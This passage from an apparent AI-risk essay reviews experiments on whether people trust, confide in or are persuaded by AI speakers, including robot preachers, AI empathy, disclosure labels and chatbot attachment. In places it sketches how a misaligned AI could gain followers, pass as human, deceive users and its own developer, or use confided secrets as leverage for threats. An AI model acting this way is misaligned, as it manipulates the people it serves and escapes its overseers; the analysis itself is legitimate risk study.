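Joshua Conrad Jackson, Yam and colleagues published three such tests in 2023, in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. The first took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. Mindar delivers a 25-minute sermon on a Buddhist scripture, turning its head and body towards different parts of the room, with sound and visual effects.

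The researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left either the building where Mindar preached or an adjacent one where a human priest preached. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could give any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the robot, 68% gave something, compared with 80% of those who had heard the priest. The share who gave the full amount did not clearly differ between the two groups.

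The researchers did not assign visitors to a preacher at random. Only 39% of those who heard Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who heard the priest, and the sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier gifts, but they could not rule out every other difference as a cause.

The robot's disadvantage was large among visitors who rated human priests as highly credible and close to zero among those who did not, which fits Henrich's theory well. A person who sees little sincerity in human clergy has little reason to find a robot less credible.

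The second test removed the main weaknesses of the first. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers randomly assigned each day a robot or a human preacher, and both delivered the same sermon. The 239 participants were each paid five Singapore dollars and could donate any part of it. The results imply that donations were at least a quarter lower on the robot's days. Visitors on those days were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. They rated the preacher 1.15 points less credible on a five-point scale, and the temple 0.8 points less.

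Human backing can give a machine authority, as it probably did in the shock experiment, but the fall in the temple's own rating suggests that a machine can also reduce its backers' credibility. This matters for organisations that might use an AI as a spokesman. The temple experiment lasted only two weeks, and the researchers assigned whole days, not individual visitors, to each condition, so a few unusual days could have affected the result.

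For the third test, 274 people recruited online in the United States, nearly all Christian, read the same sermon. Some believed a preacher had written it, and others believed an AI had. One of the researchers had written it before ChatGPT existed. Participants then imagined hearing it at their own place of worship.

| Rating on a 10-point scale | "AI" sermon | "Human" sermon |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to their church and faith | 5.41 | 6.41 |
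| Author's credibility | 4.40 | 7.55 |
| Author's likability | 4.13 | 7.65 |
| Author's capacity to think and feel | 3.28 | 8.57 |

The author's credibility fell by about three points, but commitment fell by only one. Even among religious people judging a religious message, much of the sermon's effect on commitment may not depend on a credible author. Or committed Christians may report commitment whatever they have just read. None of the three tests included people who heard no sermon, so they show that the machine did worse than a human, but not whether its sermon did more good or harm than no sermon at all.

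These results support the view that human standing matters, in the kind of setting where the theory predicts it will matter most, but they fall well short of showing that it is necessary. Two thirds of Mindar's listeners donated, even though Mindar could not answer questions, remember visitors or adapt its sermon. A modern chatbot can do all three, but no comparable experiment has tested whether that makes up for its inability to sacrifice anything.

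### Sympathy from a machine

Leaders also win loyalty by caring for their followers. Many members of the People's Temple found a family there before they took up its cause. A machine can produce sympathetic words, but people may value sympathy partly because it comes from a person who feels for them and has given them time. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of their source, researchers have to vary the text and readers' beliefs about its author independently.

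In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had participants describe a difficult situation in their own lives. Each received a reply from another person or from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot of the time. The researchers also varied whether the reply was labeled as human or AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but USC reports that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from an AI.

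The AI's better words roughly made up for its lower standing. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, which reviews the experiment, reports that people felt equally heard by humans and by AI when the labels were accurate.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, isolated the effect of the source more thoroughly. Across nine studies, 6,282 people shared an emotional experience and received a reply, always written by an AI but labelled as human or AI. People who thought a human had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The difference held for short and long replies, for quick and slow ones, and across several language models.

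The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and less from those that showed understanding. This is what we would expect if people think a machine can understand them but cannot feel with them. People also rated a reply as less supportive when they only suspected that an AI had helped the supposed human write it.

Newer work suggests the penalty shrinks when the problem is someone else's. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people judge advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. The average ratings from their first experiment, on a five-point scale, allow a direct comparison.

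| What people rated | Human text, human label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the advice | 3.64 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Author detects the friend's feelings | 3.58 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Author wants to engage with the friend | 3.96 | 4.32 | 4.13 |
| Author has had similar feelings or experiences | 3.46 | 3.34 | 3.23 |

The first and second columns of figures differ only in the words, and the second and third differ only in the label. The AI's words raised satisfaction by 0.49 points and the AI label lowered it by 0.22, so the AI still scored higher when people knew what it was. The human author scored slightly higher only on shared experience, and that difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The label effects also fell short of the researchers' standard for significance.

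These comparisons favor the AI in that the human texts came from ordinary people doing a short writing task, not from close friends or counsellors. They also understate what AI can do now, because the AI texts came from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. The researchers chose the most human-sounding texts from each source, and they excluded 288 of the 931 participants for failing to correctly recall their instructions, including what they had or hadn't been told about authorship. This suggests that many people pay little attention to a label.

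Better human writers do not necessarily close the gap. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compared AI replies with those of trained crisis responders. Observers found the AI more compassionate, even when they knew which replies were the AI's. But the observers were not in distress. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that feeling and being invested in a relationship are among the qualities that make support effective, and that people see AI as incapable of either. An observer grading a reply may care less about these qualities than someone who needs comfort.

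### Choosing whom to turn to

In ordinary life people choose whom to confide in, but experiments that assign them a comforter leave out that choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose. Participants imagined painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source.

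People chose to get a reply from a human more often than from an AI. But when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better than the human ones, as more effective at making them feel heard, and as having taken more effort. This result held across four studies. In the third, the human replies came from crisis responders and from other writers whom raters had judged highly empathetic. In the fourth, participants described their own experiences instead of imagining someone else's.

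Participants rated only the replies they had chosen, so people who like AI contributed more of the AI ratings, which could account for some of AI's apparent superiority. The preference for humans is harder to dismiss, and Rubin and colleagues found it too. Festor and colleagues report that participants in Rubin's research would rather wait considerably longer for a human's reply than take an AI's immediately.

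This preference handicaps a would-be leader at the start, before anyone has come to listen. It may matter less for an AI that people already use for other things. Someone who opens a chatbot for help with a tax form and mentions a divorce will get a sympathetic reply without having chosen the chatbot as a comforter. Many people also have no human to turn to at two in the morning.

None of these studies measured what people would do for a machine that had comforted them. People may feel heard by a speaker without being willing to make a sacrifice at the speaker's request, and reactions to a single reply are weak evidence about an attachment that grows over months.

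### When a speaker needs something to lose

A speaker needs to be able to make a personal sacrifice mainly when listeners cannot check what they are getting. A person who asks for a correction to a computer program can run the corrected program, and a person who wants comfort knows whether they feel better. Neither needs the helper to have made a sacrifice first, such as fasting, so in these cases a machine can rely on the quality of what it provides.

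People can also obey orders from a speaker who has nothing at stake, as long as they accept the institution behind the orders, as in Weber's legal authority. Soldiers and clerks obey many instructions from people whose sincerity they have never considered.

A penalty for deception matters more when people must take someone's word. Suppose a speaker could gain *G* by deceiving a listener, but has a probability *q* of being caught and losing *L*. A speaker who cares only about these things will stay honest if *q* × *L* is greater than *G*. With a gain of 10 and a one-in-five chance of being caught, the possible loss must exceed 50. A doctor who could lose a licence may meet that condition, but a machine with nothing to lose can't, however small the gain.

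An AI's developer can lose customers or a lawsuit, and that may be a reasonable ground for trusting the AI where the developer controls what it does. But those losses would not deter an AI that pursues its own aims, so they are no reason to trust it. People may miss this distinction, and such an AI would then benefit from its developer's reputation while deceiving both them and the developer.

A speaker most needs to make a personal sacrifice when asking people to give up their savings, families or lives for a claim that no one can check, such as a promise of salvation or of victory in a distant future. Historical leaders have an advantage over AI here. A prophet who goes to prison for a prophecy gives followers a reason to believe it that a chatbot cannot match, unless they already think that the chatbot can suffer.

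Followers can make the sacrifices that an AI leader cannot. Henrich's theory applies to anyone people learn from, and most converts learn from other believers. Newcomers to the group that Lofland and Stark studied could see what its members had given up, whatever they thought of its founder in Korea. If a few people made serious sacrifices for an AI's message, their conduct could persuade others in the ordinary human way. The machine's inability to sacrifice would then mainly make it harder to win over those first few, who would have to give up a great deal without having seen anyone else do so.

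## What changes when people are told they are talking to an AI

Visitors to the temple in Kyoto could see that their preacher was a robot. People online may have to guess whether they are talking to an AI, or may find out only from a notice.

European law treats users' knowledge that they are talking to an AI as a form of protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, explain that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots and similar systems to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. The Act exempts cases where this would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and it doesn't prescribe what the notice should look like.

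A developer might also argue that people recognise a chatbot without being told and discount what it says. Both this argument and the law rest on the assumption that people are harder to persuade once they know they are talking to an AI.

### What different experiments can show

Some experiments test identity disclosure, a notice that the speaker or text is an AI or was made by one, by adding the notice to a chatbot and comparing people who saw it with people who did not. Others test the effect of believing that the speaker is an AI by giving everyone the same speaker but telling some people that it is an AI and others that it is a person. A third group of experiments doesn't tell people that the speaker is an AI and compares its results with those of real people. These experiments show what an AI could achieve in disguise, but not what would happen if its audience knew.

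A notice can work only on people who didn't already know. Suppose a conversation moves people by *a* points when they think the speaker is an AI and by *h* points when they think it is human. If a notice raises the share who think it is an AI from *k*₀ to *k*₁, the average effect changes by

(*k*₁ − *k*₀) × (*a* − *h*).

With invented values of 6 for *a* and 12 for *h*, a notice that raises the share of people who know from 10% to 90% would lower the average by 4.8 points. If 98% already knew, informing everyone else would lower it by only 0.12 points, which no ordinary experiment could detect. So when a notice has no detectable effect, the knowledge may not matter, or nearly everyone may have had it already.

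### Labelling a chatbot that everyone recognises

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. They asked 1,500 British adults to rate their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then had two to six exchanges with a chatbot that argued for the policy on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy", and afterwards rated their support again. The researchers picked issues on which AI had been persuasive before. They also gave the chatbot the most effective instructions from earlier research, which told it to rely on facts and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

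Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and its server received no information about which notice, if any, a person had seen. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. The card stayed up for at least ten seconds, and banners repeated the message during the chat.

The last group also saw an intent disclosure, which stated that the chatbot had instructions to change the reader's opinion and named the position it would argue for. It quoted those instructions, including the order to conceal their purpose.

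| Notice | People | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

The label alone made almost no difference. The researchers estimated its effect at 0.06 points after adjusting for people's starting opinions and the issue they discussed.

A small study can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. The results ruled out anything larger, with a margin of error from about −2 to +2 points. The label may have reduced the chatbot's effect, but probably by no more than a sixth.

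The participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it remembered it. But it gave them no new information, because between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including those shown no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people shown no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Hardly anyone in the experiment thought they were talking to a person, so it tested only the effect of the notice. It can't show whether participants would have changed their minds more if they had believed the AI was human. It does show that people can know they are talking to a machine and still shift their views by 13 points after a short conversation, at least on issues where AI persuasion works well.

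### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The intent disclosure roughly halved the persuasive effect, reducing it by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (margin of error 4.4 to 9.3). The estimates showed a reduction on all 60 issues. People who saw the disclosure looked for flaws and thought of objections more. They also found the conversation more manipulative, felt colder towards the chatbot and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign, though they were not clearly angrier.

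People who saw the notice wrote slightly more messages than those who did not, so they had not lost interest. Their views still moved by 6.3 points, although they had read that the chatbot was meant to change their minds and had been instructed not to say so. The experiment had no control group that talked about something else, so some of that shift may have come from answering the same questions twice.

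*Just the Facts* points to a smaller effect. Conspiracy believers who were told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds lowered their confidence in the theory by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 for those who got no warning. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, but its estimates give at least a 97% probability that the AI's effect on the warned group was at least half its effect on the unwarned group.

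The difference in wording may explain the gap between the two results. The British participants learned that someone had told the chatbot to hide its aim, while the conspiracy believers learned only that it had an aim. People may object to concealment more than to persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test the parts of their notice separately, so this is a guess.

A chatbot can also become less persuasive when people learn whose side it is on, as the warning about ChatGPT's political bias showed. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive the conversation had been by 0.31 standard deviations, but lowered their general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10. Participants seem to have discounted ChatGPT without losing much trust in other chatbots.

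Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU could borrow from its rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors. They warn that notices disclosing a chatbot's intent might lose their effect as people get used to seeing them, and that whoever runs the chatbot could lie about its purpose. If an AI pursued aims of its own, even an honest company could not write an accurate notice, because it would not know what those aims were.

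### Changing who people think is speaking

To test the effect of believing that a speaker is an AI, researchers need a speaker who could plausibly be human, so a short text works well. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI had written every message, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

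Most readers believed the label they saw (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human one). Among those who saw no label, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI, and the rest were unsure. The AI label therefore gave many readers new information, unlike the label on the British chatbot.

The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. They were 1.0 point less persuasive when labeled as AI-written than when labeled as human-written, with a margin of error from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Among people who believed the label, the gap was 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Knowing that an AI wrote a text might therefore reduce its effect, but a reduction of more than about a third is unlikely.

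Among older readers, however, the AI label reduced the effect by about 3 points compared with the human label. The researchers also chose obscure issues on which few people had firm views, and the data come from 2024, when many readers had less experience with AI.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the same thing in live conversation. They recruited 955 people who believed either a conspiracy theory or some other claim that experts reject. An AI argued against each person's belief over two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others had read that their partner was an "expert". The researchers also varied whether the AI wrote in a more human style.

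Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Neither the label nor the writing style made a clear difference.

The disguise worked only partly. In their final comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If only the 45% were fooled, a true effect of 4 points would have shown up as less than 2, which is easy to miss. However, there was no clear difference in how much people changed their views between those who thought their partner was human and those who suspected an AI.

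These results conflict with those of Ballot and colleagues, whose participants lost nearly twice as much confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories when they thought the chatbot was human. The conflict could be due to the experiments' different cover stories or to the subject, since people may particularly want to hear from a person about health. In both experiments, participants who knew they were talking to an AI still changed their minds by a clear margin.

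### Why people may argue less with a machine

One line of research finds that people are persuaded more when they think they are talking to an AI rather than a person. Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants thought they were talking to either a chatbot or another participant, but an AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) explains that people argued less with the supposed AI and were persuaded more.

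People who thought they were talking to a person used "but" and "however" more often, disagreed more openly and gave more reasons for their own view. Tomaino thinks that giving reasons for a view strengthens it, so people who argue back end up more convinced of their original position, whatever the other side says.

Tomaino attributes the difference to a belief that an AI is harder to persuade than a human, which people reported in pilot studies. Many thought an AI could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code. There seems little point in trying to change a chatbot's mind, whereas it is satisfying to change another person's.

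Three further tests support this explanation. When participants learned that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers gave them the goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they could not answer, the AI had no advantage.

This last result fits what Gallegos and colleagues found, because their readers couldn't reply either. The theory also fits Boissin's conversations. Participants used a narrower vocabulary with the supposed AI, but they did not clearly differ in how often they used the connecting words that mark an argument. If people argued as much with both partners, the theory predicts equal persuasion, which is what Boissin and colleagues found. In the British experiment, disclosing intent increased counterarguing and reduced persuasion.

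Tomaino's essay doesn't give the size of the AI's advantage. Few people care deeply about when to exercise, whereas a believer in a conspiracy theory has more to defend. People may also be more open to a machine for other reasons, such as its apparent lack of bias. Walsh quotes Tormala as saying that people often don't want to listen when a person tries to convince them.

An experiment on debates with GPT-4, an older model, seems to point the same way. According to PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*, people who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to change their opinions. But they formed that belief themselves after seeing the arguments, and some may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

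### Whether the source or the evidence does the work

*Just the Facts* examines why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. One possible reason is that people defer to AI because they think it is neutral and knowledgeable. If so, the effect should depend heavily on how much they trust AI and weaken once the AI no longer looks neutral.

Trust in AI made only a small difference. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point on a seven-point trust scale added 2.1 points to the effect. People with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't detectably weaken the effect, even though a debating opponent is plainly not neutral.

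Removing the evidence weakened the effect. Without it, about 6% of people who had leaned towards believing the theory ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% after the normal conversation. A single written message containing evidence kept about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the effect did not require back-and-forth. The paper suggests that humans might do as well if they could produce the same evidence.

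The effect also held among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement with their belief from friends and family. The conversation lowered their belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. A private talk with a known machine can therefore overcome some of the influence of a group. But these participants only changed a rating on a screen, and nobody asked them to tell their families.

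Evidence works well against a theory that makes checkable claims, but it is less useful to a demagogue who offers belonging or revenge. None of these experiments tested whether people would accept such an offer from something they knew was a machine.

### Where the label costs more

An experiment from before ChatGPT found a much larger penalty. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a voice chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as proficient sales staff when it didn't say it was a chatbot, but saying so at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

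The chatbot followed a rigid script, and people in 2019 had good reason to expect little of such machines, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen now. But customers could hang up, which participants in most later experiments could not do.

A persuader's total effect depends on how many people stay to listen and how much it moves those who stay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had to complete two exchanges with the chatbot before they could continue the survey. Of the 1,025 people who reached a page with a notice, only 15 quit before the chat began. The researchers acknowledge that an unpaid stranger might have closed the window at once. The customers' reaction is most relevant to an AI that contacts people who didn't ask to hear from it.

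Telling people they will talk to an AI doesn't always make them more likely to drop out. In Boissin's experiment, 42.7% of the people who expected an AI dropped out, compared with 47.5% of those who expected an expert.

Even an 80% drop in success would fall far short of showing that an AI is unable to persuade people. In the earlier invented example, a human persuader succeeded in 2% of conversations. If an AI matched that rate while passing as human, and disclosing that it was an AI cut the rate by 80%, it would still succeed in 0.4% of conversations. Over a thousand independent conversations, it would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

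Labels on AI-generated images also have a clear effect. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they reduced people's belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone took it there, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. Learning that an AI wrote an argument doesn't weaken the argument in this way, because readers can still judge the reasoning.

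Readers often take the facts in a text on trust, which may be why some experiments have found that labeling a written message as AI-written weakens it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes three studies by Ji and Zhang of texts that corrected false health claims. People thought the AI's texts had better arguments and more emotional appeal than the human ones but were less credible. The "AI-written" label made a message less persuasive, and strong arguments made up for only part of the loss.

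The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for political arguments by Teigen and colleagues. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper in which corrections written by an AI were more persuasive when people thought they came from a human expert. Together with Ballot's experiment, this is too much evidence to dismiss. An AI is sometimes less persuasive because people know it is a machine, and this seems to be true when it corrects their beliefs about health.

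### Why ratings, opinions and money can diverge

People often rate a text lower when they think an AI wrote it, as they did with sympathetic replies. Gallegos and colleagues cite examples of this human favoritism from news, public health and social media, but point out that how highly people rate a political message is not necessarily related to how much it changes their minds. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean that a known machine will persuade badly, because someone can dislike a message and still learn from it.

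The opposite can also happen. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97. Before the draw, each person decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with an AI, some with another participant, and others decided alone. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a human.

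People thought the AI was more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but it did not change what they gave. The difference in trust was 0.92 standard deviations, which means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the AI adviser would report more trust about three times in four.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
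| Words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | |
| Conversations in which the adviser approved of the person's plan | 87% | 47% | |
| Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | |

The differences in donations could easily be due to chance. Compared with having no adviser, the AI's true effect could be anything from reducing donations by about £10 to increasing them by about £1.

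The chat records may explain why so much trust had so little effect. Neither kind of adviser had been told to push for a donation, and both suggested almost the same amounts. When the researchers asked the AI directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it mostly went along with what the person already wanted. People also saw the more agreeable advisers as less manipulative, so some of the trust may have come from the AI agreeing with them.

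A trusted adviser has a chance to influence someone but still has to push in some direction. Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI to raise donations, and it did about three times as well as professional canvassers. Their participants did not learn whether they were talking to an AI, so the experiment differs from that of Maier and colleagues in more than the AI's instructions. Still, the findings of Maier and colleagues should not reassure a developer much, because their AI had the users' trust but lacked a purpose of its own, which is what would worry a safety team.

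Stated intentions can also differ from behaviour. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang that combined 121 experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do. People may be reluctant to say they will follow a machine and then follow it anyway. Most of those experiments predate current chatbots, so the finding is more useful for deciding how to measure persuasion than for judging what AI can do today.

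A rating shows how people judge the speaker, and an attitude scale shows whether the message changed their view. A purchase also depends on whether they stayed to listen, could afford the product and wanted it. An AI label can reduce one of these without affecting the others. These experiments measured behavior least, although it matters most for the harms at issue here.

### A known machine with a good or bad record

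In most of these experiments, people met the AI once and knew only that it was an AI. A regular user also knows how good its advice has been. Jones and colleagues tested advisers with such a track record. Although 94% of participants knew when their adviser was an AI, participants followed AI advisers more often than human ones.

Being known as a machine seems to have helped the AI on puzzles about physics and probability, or at least not to have hurt it. The comparison with human advisers doesn't isolate the effect of this knowledge, because those advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well. An AI that talked a question through was also much more persuasive than a one-line hint stating its answer, so most of its influence did not come from people knowing that the advice came from a machine.

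The AI's advice was no safer to follow after it had given four correct answers in a row, and it could still talk students into a wrong one. Arguing for the truth gave it an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Across the conversations, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, which fits the favourable ratings that Maier's agreeable AI received.

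An AI label contains none of this information. A notice giving the adviser's error rate might be more useful, since trust fell when people learned the right answers. But someone would have to know the error rate, and political or moral questions may have no agreed answers to measure it against.

### Passing for human

An AI that breaks the rules can leave out the notice that it is an AI and claim to be a person. How much this would change its persuasive effect depends on which of these experiments is the best guide. Ballot's results suggest that the effect might nearly double, Boissin's that it would grow little or not at all, and Tomaino's that it would shrink somewhat. On a sales call, the AI might become much more persuasive.

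An AI might also struggle to pass as a person. Almost everyone recognised the unlabelled British chatbot, which wrote long, polished messages full of facts, and about 75% of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed what it was. An AI could write shorter and rougher messages to seem human, but when Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. Hiding may therefore require an AI to leave out some of the information that makes it persuasive.

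People now have trouble convincing others that they are human. Maier and colleagues promised their participants that there was no deception, yet only 64% of those who talked to a human adviser believed the adviser was human. A prophet or recruiter who works by text today can no longer count on being taken for human, so AI's disadvantage in that setting is smaller than a comparison with past leaders would suggest, although a human suspected of being a machine can still arrange to meet in person.

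## Users who trust a chatbot more than people

Most of the label experiments measured average reactions to an AI that people had just encountered. Some people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a friend, and a few have come to serious harm after trusting one. If they trust it because it is a machine, knowing that it is one can make it more persuasive to the people most at risk. But illness or loneliness may explain both the trust and the harm, in which case the chatbot may have contributed less than it seems.

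### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb about machines in general that people apply to a particular machine. Its positive form is the assumption that machines are accurate, objective and free of personal motives, and its negative form is the assumption that they are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. One person can hold both beliefs, and trust a chatbot with a tax calculation but not with a question about a marriage.

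The positive form seems to increase trust, but not enough to make people generally trust machines more than humans. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 291 American adults, found that people trusted a fact-checker more when its interface brought the positive form to mind. But *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), which tested 480 people, found that AI fact-checkers triggered the machine heuristic more strongly than human ones yet got lower ratings for quality.

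Chen, Dai and Mou (2026), in *AI Claims Authority*, found that an AI lost credibility when it corrected false claims by appealing to its own authority instead of evidence. The loss was smaller among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic and among those with authoritarian personalities. The people most willing to believe a machine without evidence may therefore be those who already tend to defer to authority.

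For *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, so everyone knew it was a machine. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026).

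People trusted the assistant more when it answered in a conversational style. The researchers think this style weakened the negative heuristic, making people less inclined to see the assistant as a mere mechanism. The assistant gained one of the benefits of seeming human, even though no one mistook it for a human.

Some participants could also check whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking a button to verify the answer reduced their trust, but a small icon warning of possible errors did not. Nearly half of the people given the choice clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Another version of the assistant required everyone to click, which partly addresses this problem. The experiment measured trust after only one answer, and believing a claim about ginger has much lower stakes than refusing chemotherapy.

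### Telling a machine what one hides from people

People find it easier to tell a chatbot a secret when they believe machines can't judge them. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions said they could tell them things that would have consequences for them if they told a person. One said, "I don't have to be on guard with it." Another held back less than with a therapist, and could talk to the companion for hours instead of one hour every other week.

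In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Shibuya (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,400 people in Japan. Of these, 152 said they used AI partly because it isn't human, so they needn't worry about what it thinks. About 45% of that group had consulted an AI about something they couldn't tell other people, compared with 10% of the other respondents.

That is a large difference, but it doesn't show that the belief led people to confide. Someone who has already told a chatbot a secret has more reason to think about why it felt safe. Most of those who confided didn't give this reason. Of the 289 people who had told an AI something they couldn't tell others, 220 had not chosen the item about its not being human.

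Making a chatbot more humanlike could even discourage people from confiding in it. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a review of research on conversational programs, reports that people may feel more judged when a program looks more human or recalls their earlier remarks precisely. The findings conflict, so this is only a possibility. But together with Liao and Sundar's result, it suggests that an AI could gain the most trust by talking easily while remaining plainly a machine. An AI that learned people's secrets this way would also have the leverage it needs to threaten them openly.

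### Who prefers the machine

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to share it with an AI or with another participant. In three studies, most chose the AI (75.5%, 69.6% and 63.2%).

Wenger and colleagues had found the opposite preference. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry less about being judged when they expect a single reply, as in Wenger's research, than when they expect a conversation. The human option was also a stranger. In a fourth study, which did not specify a stranger and let people choose both options, 82% said they would talk to a human about personal issues and 25% said they would talk to an AI. Trusting a chatbot more than people may often mean trusting it more than strangers.

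The two groups differed in their fear of judgment. People who chose the AI thought a human would be slightly more supportive but much more judgmental, while those who chose a human expected much more support from a human and no difference in judgment.

In the second and third studies, 944 people then talked by text for five minutes with a partner they knew to be an AI or a human. The researchers assigned partners regardless of what people had chosen. People who had chosen an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a human. Those who had chosen a human but got an AI mostly did not, although the AI's replies to both groups scored as equally empathetic on an automated check.

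Afterwards, people said whom they would choose next time. The researchers stress that those who had talked to an AI were more likely to choose an AI, but their counts can also be compared with the same people's initial choices.

| Partner they talked to | Chose the AI beforehand | Chose the AI for next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Five minutes with a human made many people less inclined to choose the AI, while the same time with an AI hardly changed their preference. The human turned out to be less judgmental than people had expected. Some of the preference for machines therefore comes from a mistaken fear of other people, at least of strangers who have agreed to be supportive.

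Longer use did move people towards the AI. In the fourth study, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those assigned personal topics, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those assigned impersonal topics, neither share changed much. An AI can therefore become a confidant through repeated conversations, even when people know it is an AI. But 2,539 people had enrolled, and those who kept up the daily chats may have been unusually fond of them. The study also recorded what people said they would do, not whom they turned to when something went wrong.

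### How common strong attachment is

According to figures that Shi and colleagues cite, around 25% of people report using AI for emotional support, but only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose chatbots are of this kind. The two figures are compatible because one counts people and the other counts conversations. Someone who seeks comfort from a chatbot in three out of 100 conversations is still among the 25%.

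Neither figure measures attachment, but OpenAI published an estimate in October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. It found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of users active in a given week, or about 1.2 million people, and in 0.03% of messages. These signs included an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

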